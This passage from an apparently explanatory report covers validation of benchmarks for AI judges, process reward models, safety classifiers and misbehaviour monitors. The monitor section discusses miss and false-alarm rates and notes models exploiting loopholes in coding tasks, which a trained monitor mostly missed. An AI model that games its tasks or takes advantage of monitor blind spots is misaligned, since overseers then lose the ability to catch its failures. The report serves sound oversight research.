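The company repeats the study when new families of judges or agents appear, and replaces tests that no longer distinguish between the judges. Desai and colleagues dropped a benchmark when the normalised gap between the best and median models was below 0.05, and the company can use that threshold as a warning sign. New agents make different mistakes, so the judges need to be checked on them too. *iOSWorld* first checked its judge on trajectories from Claude Opus 4.6, then on 64 more from Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini.

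The company also keeps some trajectories private. Rosset and colleagues improved their judge over 32 experiments, measuring each version's agreement with human labels. A developer who works this way gradually fits the judge to those labels, so the final score should come from trajectories not used during development.

### When to average scores

The company can average its two outcome tests because they measure the same construct and correlate at 0.80 after correction for noise. Averaging also reduces the influence of either test's format. The company should report outcome and process scores separately because its two uses depend on different traits, and the scores correlate at 0.56 across formats after correction, with an upper confidence limit of about 0.81.

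Developers can average subsets that measure the same quality. These subsets should have corrected correlations of perhaps 0.8 or more and no large reversals between models. Developers can also average unrelated subsets if the intended use determines the weights. For example, a company whose tasks are 70% bookings and 30% research could weight those subsets 70/30.

A profile of subset scores is better than an overall average when models rank differently across subsets or when a high score on one subset can't make up for a low score on another. On LongJudgeBench, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, the ranking depends on the task. With no rubric or reference material, Qwen3-Max matched 70.7% of expert comparisons of how well scientific surveys were structured, and GPT-5.2 matched 41.9%. On checking long solutions, GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% and Qwen3-Max scored 53.2%. The overall averages, 58.1%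 for Qwen3-Max and 46.1% for GPT-5.2, would mislead a developer who needs solutions checked.

### Step-by-step reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, not just the final answer. The usual test is ProcessBench, which *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) uses alongside best-of-N selection. ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions to math problems, and experts have marked the first wrong step in each solution that has one. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the score as the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones.

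PRMBench, another benchmark for these models, instead takes an arithmetic mean of two component scores, according to *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026). The type of mean can change a ranking. Suppose one model has component scores of 90 and 30, and another has 55 on both. The second model ranks higher by harmonic mean (55 to 45), but the first ranks higher by arithmetic mean (60 to 55).

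Some process reward models produce a raw number for each step, so researchers have to choose a cut-off below which a step counts as a mistake. For three such models, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the cut-off that gives the highest score on one part of ProcessBench. This slightly inflates their scores, and choosing the cut-off on separate data would avoid this.

To test a model in use, developers also have to combine its step scores into one score for each solution. The same paper multiplies the step scores for some models and takes the lowest for others. A solution with five steps scored 0.9 each gets 0.59 by multiplication and 0.9 by the lowest score. A solution with four steps scored 1 and one scored 0.7 gets 0.7 either way, so it ranks above the first solution by multiplication and below it by the lowest score.

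Reliability estimates should count whole solutions or trajectories instead of steps. In AgentProcessBench, every step that depends on an earlier mistake also counts as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake, so the 8,509 steps are far from independent.

### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier decides whether a request, a response or a trajectory breaks a policy. That policy is the construct the benchmark should measure, and annotators may find some parts of it harder to apply than others. For *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark of agent trajectories, three annotators relabelled 50 unsafe trajectories. On average they matched the final labels 84.7% of the time for the source of the risk and for the type of harm, but only 67.3% for the way the agent failed. The labels for how the agent failed need clearer definitions before scores on them can separate good classifiers from bad ones.

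Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for detecting unsafe content often disagree, so developers should check that the benchmarks apply the same policy before comparing classifiers across them. Each test also needs harmless items that resemble harmful ones, since a classifier that blocks everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

### Monitors and rare misconduct

A monitor looks for misbehaviour in what another model writes or does. Misconduct is usually rare, which makes accuracy a misleading score. Suppose 100 of 100,000 trajectories contain misconduct, and a monitor is right about 95% of both the bad and the harmless ones:

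| | Trajectories | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms (1.9%) are real. On a benchmark where half the items contain misconduct, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. A monitor that never raised an alarm would also score higher on accuracy, because it would be right 99.9% of the time in the example.

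For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about 0.095% of harmless trajectories. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, developers would need to run the monitor on about 3,000 harmless trajectories with no false alarms. They would need only 300 examples of misconduct to measure a 5% miss rate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 monitors on 1,505 examples of misbehaviour and 1,505 matching harmless ones. Even a monitor that raised no false alarms on this benchmark could still raise them on up to 0.2% of harmless examples in general. The benchmark is better suited to comparing monitors than to predicting how many alarms a company would have to review.

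The comparison also has to account for how readily each monitor raises an alarm. Across the 22 monitors, those with lower miss rates tend to have higher false-alarm rates (the correlation is −0.54). Suppose a monitor's suspicion scores for harmless and bad cases follow bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart. With a cut-off halfway between them, it misses 16% of the bad cases and flags 16% of the harmless ones. With a higher cut-off, it misses 31% and flags 7%, although it distinguishes the cases equally well. Developers should therefore compare miss rates at the same false-alarm rate, chosen according to how many alarms their reviewers can handle.

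A benchmark suite should report results separately for each kind of misbehaviour, because a monitor can catch one kind and miss another. After Yang and colleagues trained a small monitor on examples of insecure code and similar violations, its miss rate on new examples of that kind fell from 59% to zero, but it missed 86% of the coding cases in which a model exploited loopholes in its task.

When a test set contains more misconduct than real use does, developers can reweight the results. For a second check of its judge, *ScopeBench* sampled equal numbers of flagged and unflagged trajectories, then weighted the results to match their real proportions. After weighting, the judge correctly cleared 90.5% of harmless trajectories. It also caught all 36 violations that the expert found, but with so few cases the true miss rate could be as high as 8%.

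Items from real use make false-alarm rates more realistic, but they need checking. *TraceDance* (2026) builds benchmarks from records of deployed agents. Two annotators checked a sample of 100 items, and both confirmed that the agent had shown the behaviour in question in only 84 of them.

### What recent benchmarks report

| Benchmark | What it tests | Evidence of validity |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | Finding the first mistake in a solution | Expert labels |
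| AgentProcessBench, by Fan and colleagues | Judging single steps of agents | 89.1% annotator agreement, relabelling without AI suggestions, a selection test |
| MobileJudgeBench, by Wang and colleagues | Judging phone agents | 88.4% annotator agreement, links to agent rankings and training results |
| CUAVerifierBench, by Rosset and colleagues | Judging agents that operate a computer | Separate human labels for process and outcome |
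| *ATBench* | Diagnosing unsafe trajectories | Relabelling by three annotators, a study of realism |
| AutoMonitor-Bench, by Yang and colleagues | Detecting misbehaviour | Matched pairs, agreement of two experts on the hardest category |

The most common evidence that a benchmark is valid is agreement with or between people. This shows that people can apply the labels consistently, but not that a high score is useful for anything. MobileJudgeBench has the strongest link to practical use. CUAVerifierBench separates two traits, so adding a second method of measuring them would complete a small trait-by-method matrix.

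A judge can also have high overall agreement with people and still make many of the errors that matter most. Rosset and colleagues note that the judge from an earlier benchmark, WebVoyager, agreed with people on 85.3% of cases in its original validation. On CUAVerifierBench, it passed at least 45% of the failed trajectories. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks and agents differ, but the false-positive rate is more useful to a company that wants to catch failures.

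### Shared item-level data

Most of these checks need item-level results, which most papers leave out. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a common format and a public repository for evaluation results. Each record lists who ran the test, the model, its settings and the scores. An optional second file holds the prompt, output and score for each item. By May 2026 the repository covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

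The settings can change the score. LLaMA 65B has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test because the evaluators used different software. Many records lack such details. Averaged over the 31 source formats, only 23% of records include the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output.

The repository already has item-level results for JudgeBench, which Batzner and colleagues used to estimate item difficulty and model ability. The repository only partly supports human preference data, which limits its use for benchmarks such as PPE Preference. A similar archive, OpenEval, holds 10.7 million responses from 444 models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), which introduces OpenEval, reports between 11 and 252 models per dataset, so some datasets have too few models for studying correlations.

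Publishing test items makes it easier for model developers to train on them. But the label audit by Land and Bikel needs only a grid of right and wrong answers. Benchmark developers could publish that grid, identifying items only by number, and keep the items private. This seems especially sensible for tests of monitors.

### Objections to the procedure

One objection is that validation is expensive. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of computing on H200 chips. If judges need 3,500 tokens per trajectory, like the good method that used the fewest tokens on MobileJudgeBench, the company would need about 2.3 billion tokens for the four tests and the selection test. That is about $2,300 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. Human labels could well cost more, since Chen and colleagues paid about $2,260 for annotations of 640 long documents. These sums are small for a company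 that trains agents, but not for every university group.

Shorter tests help with later rounds, once researchers have run the full tests on many models to learn which items are informative. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten items, chosen to suit each model, could recover the scores on several safety benchmarks at 1% to 3% of the usual cost. But ten items are too few to establish a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

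Another objection is that no agreed standard exists to validate against. Desai and colleagues accept this for AI benchmarks in general, and compare each benchmark with the whole group that shares its concept instead of with a single reference. The group can share a flaw, so agreement within it is only moderate evidence of validity. Failures are more informative, because a process test that can't detect a mistake researchers inserted themselves has a problem whatever the right standard is.

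When a judge has a single fixed use, the outcome in that use is largely what matters. If the company only ever wanted to choose among eight attempts by one agent, the selection test would be a better guide than the other four. But its result may not hold for the next agent, and it doesn't show why a judge fails. For rare misconduct, a company may have to wait a long time for enough real cases to measure anything, so it has to rely on constructed tests and on evidence that those tests measure the right thing.
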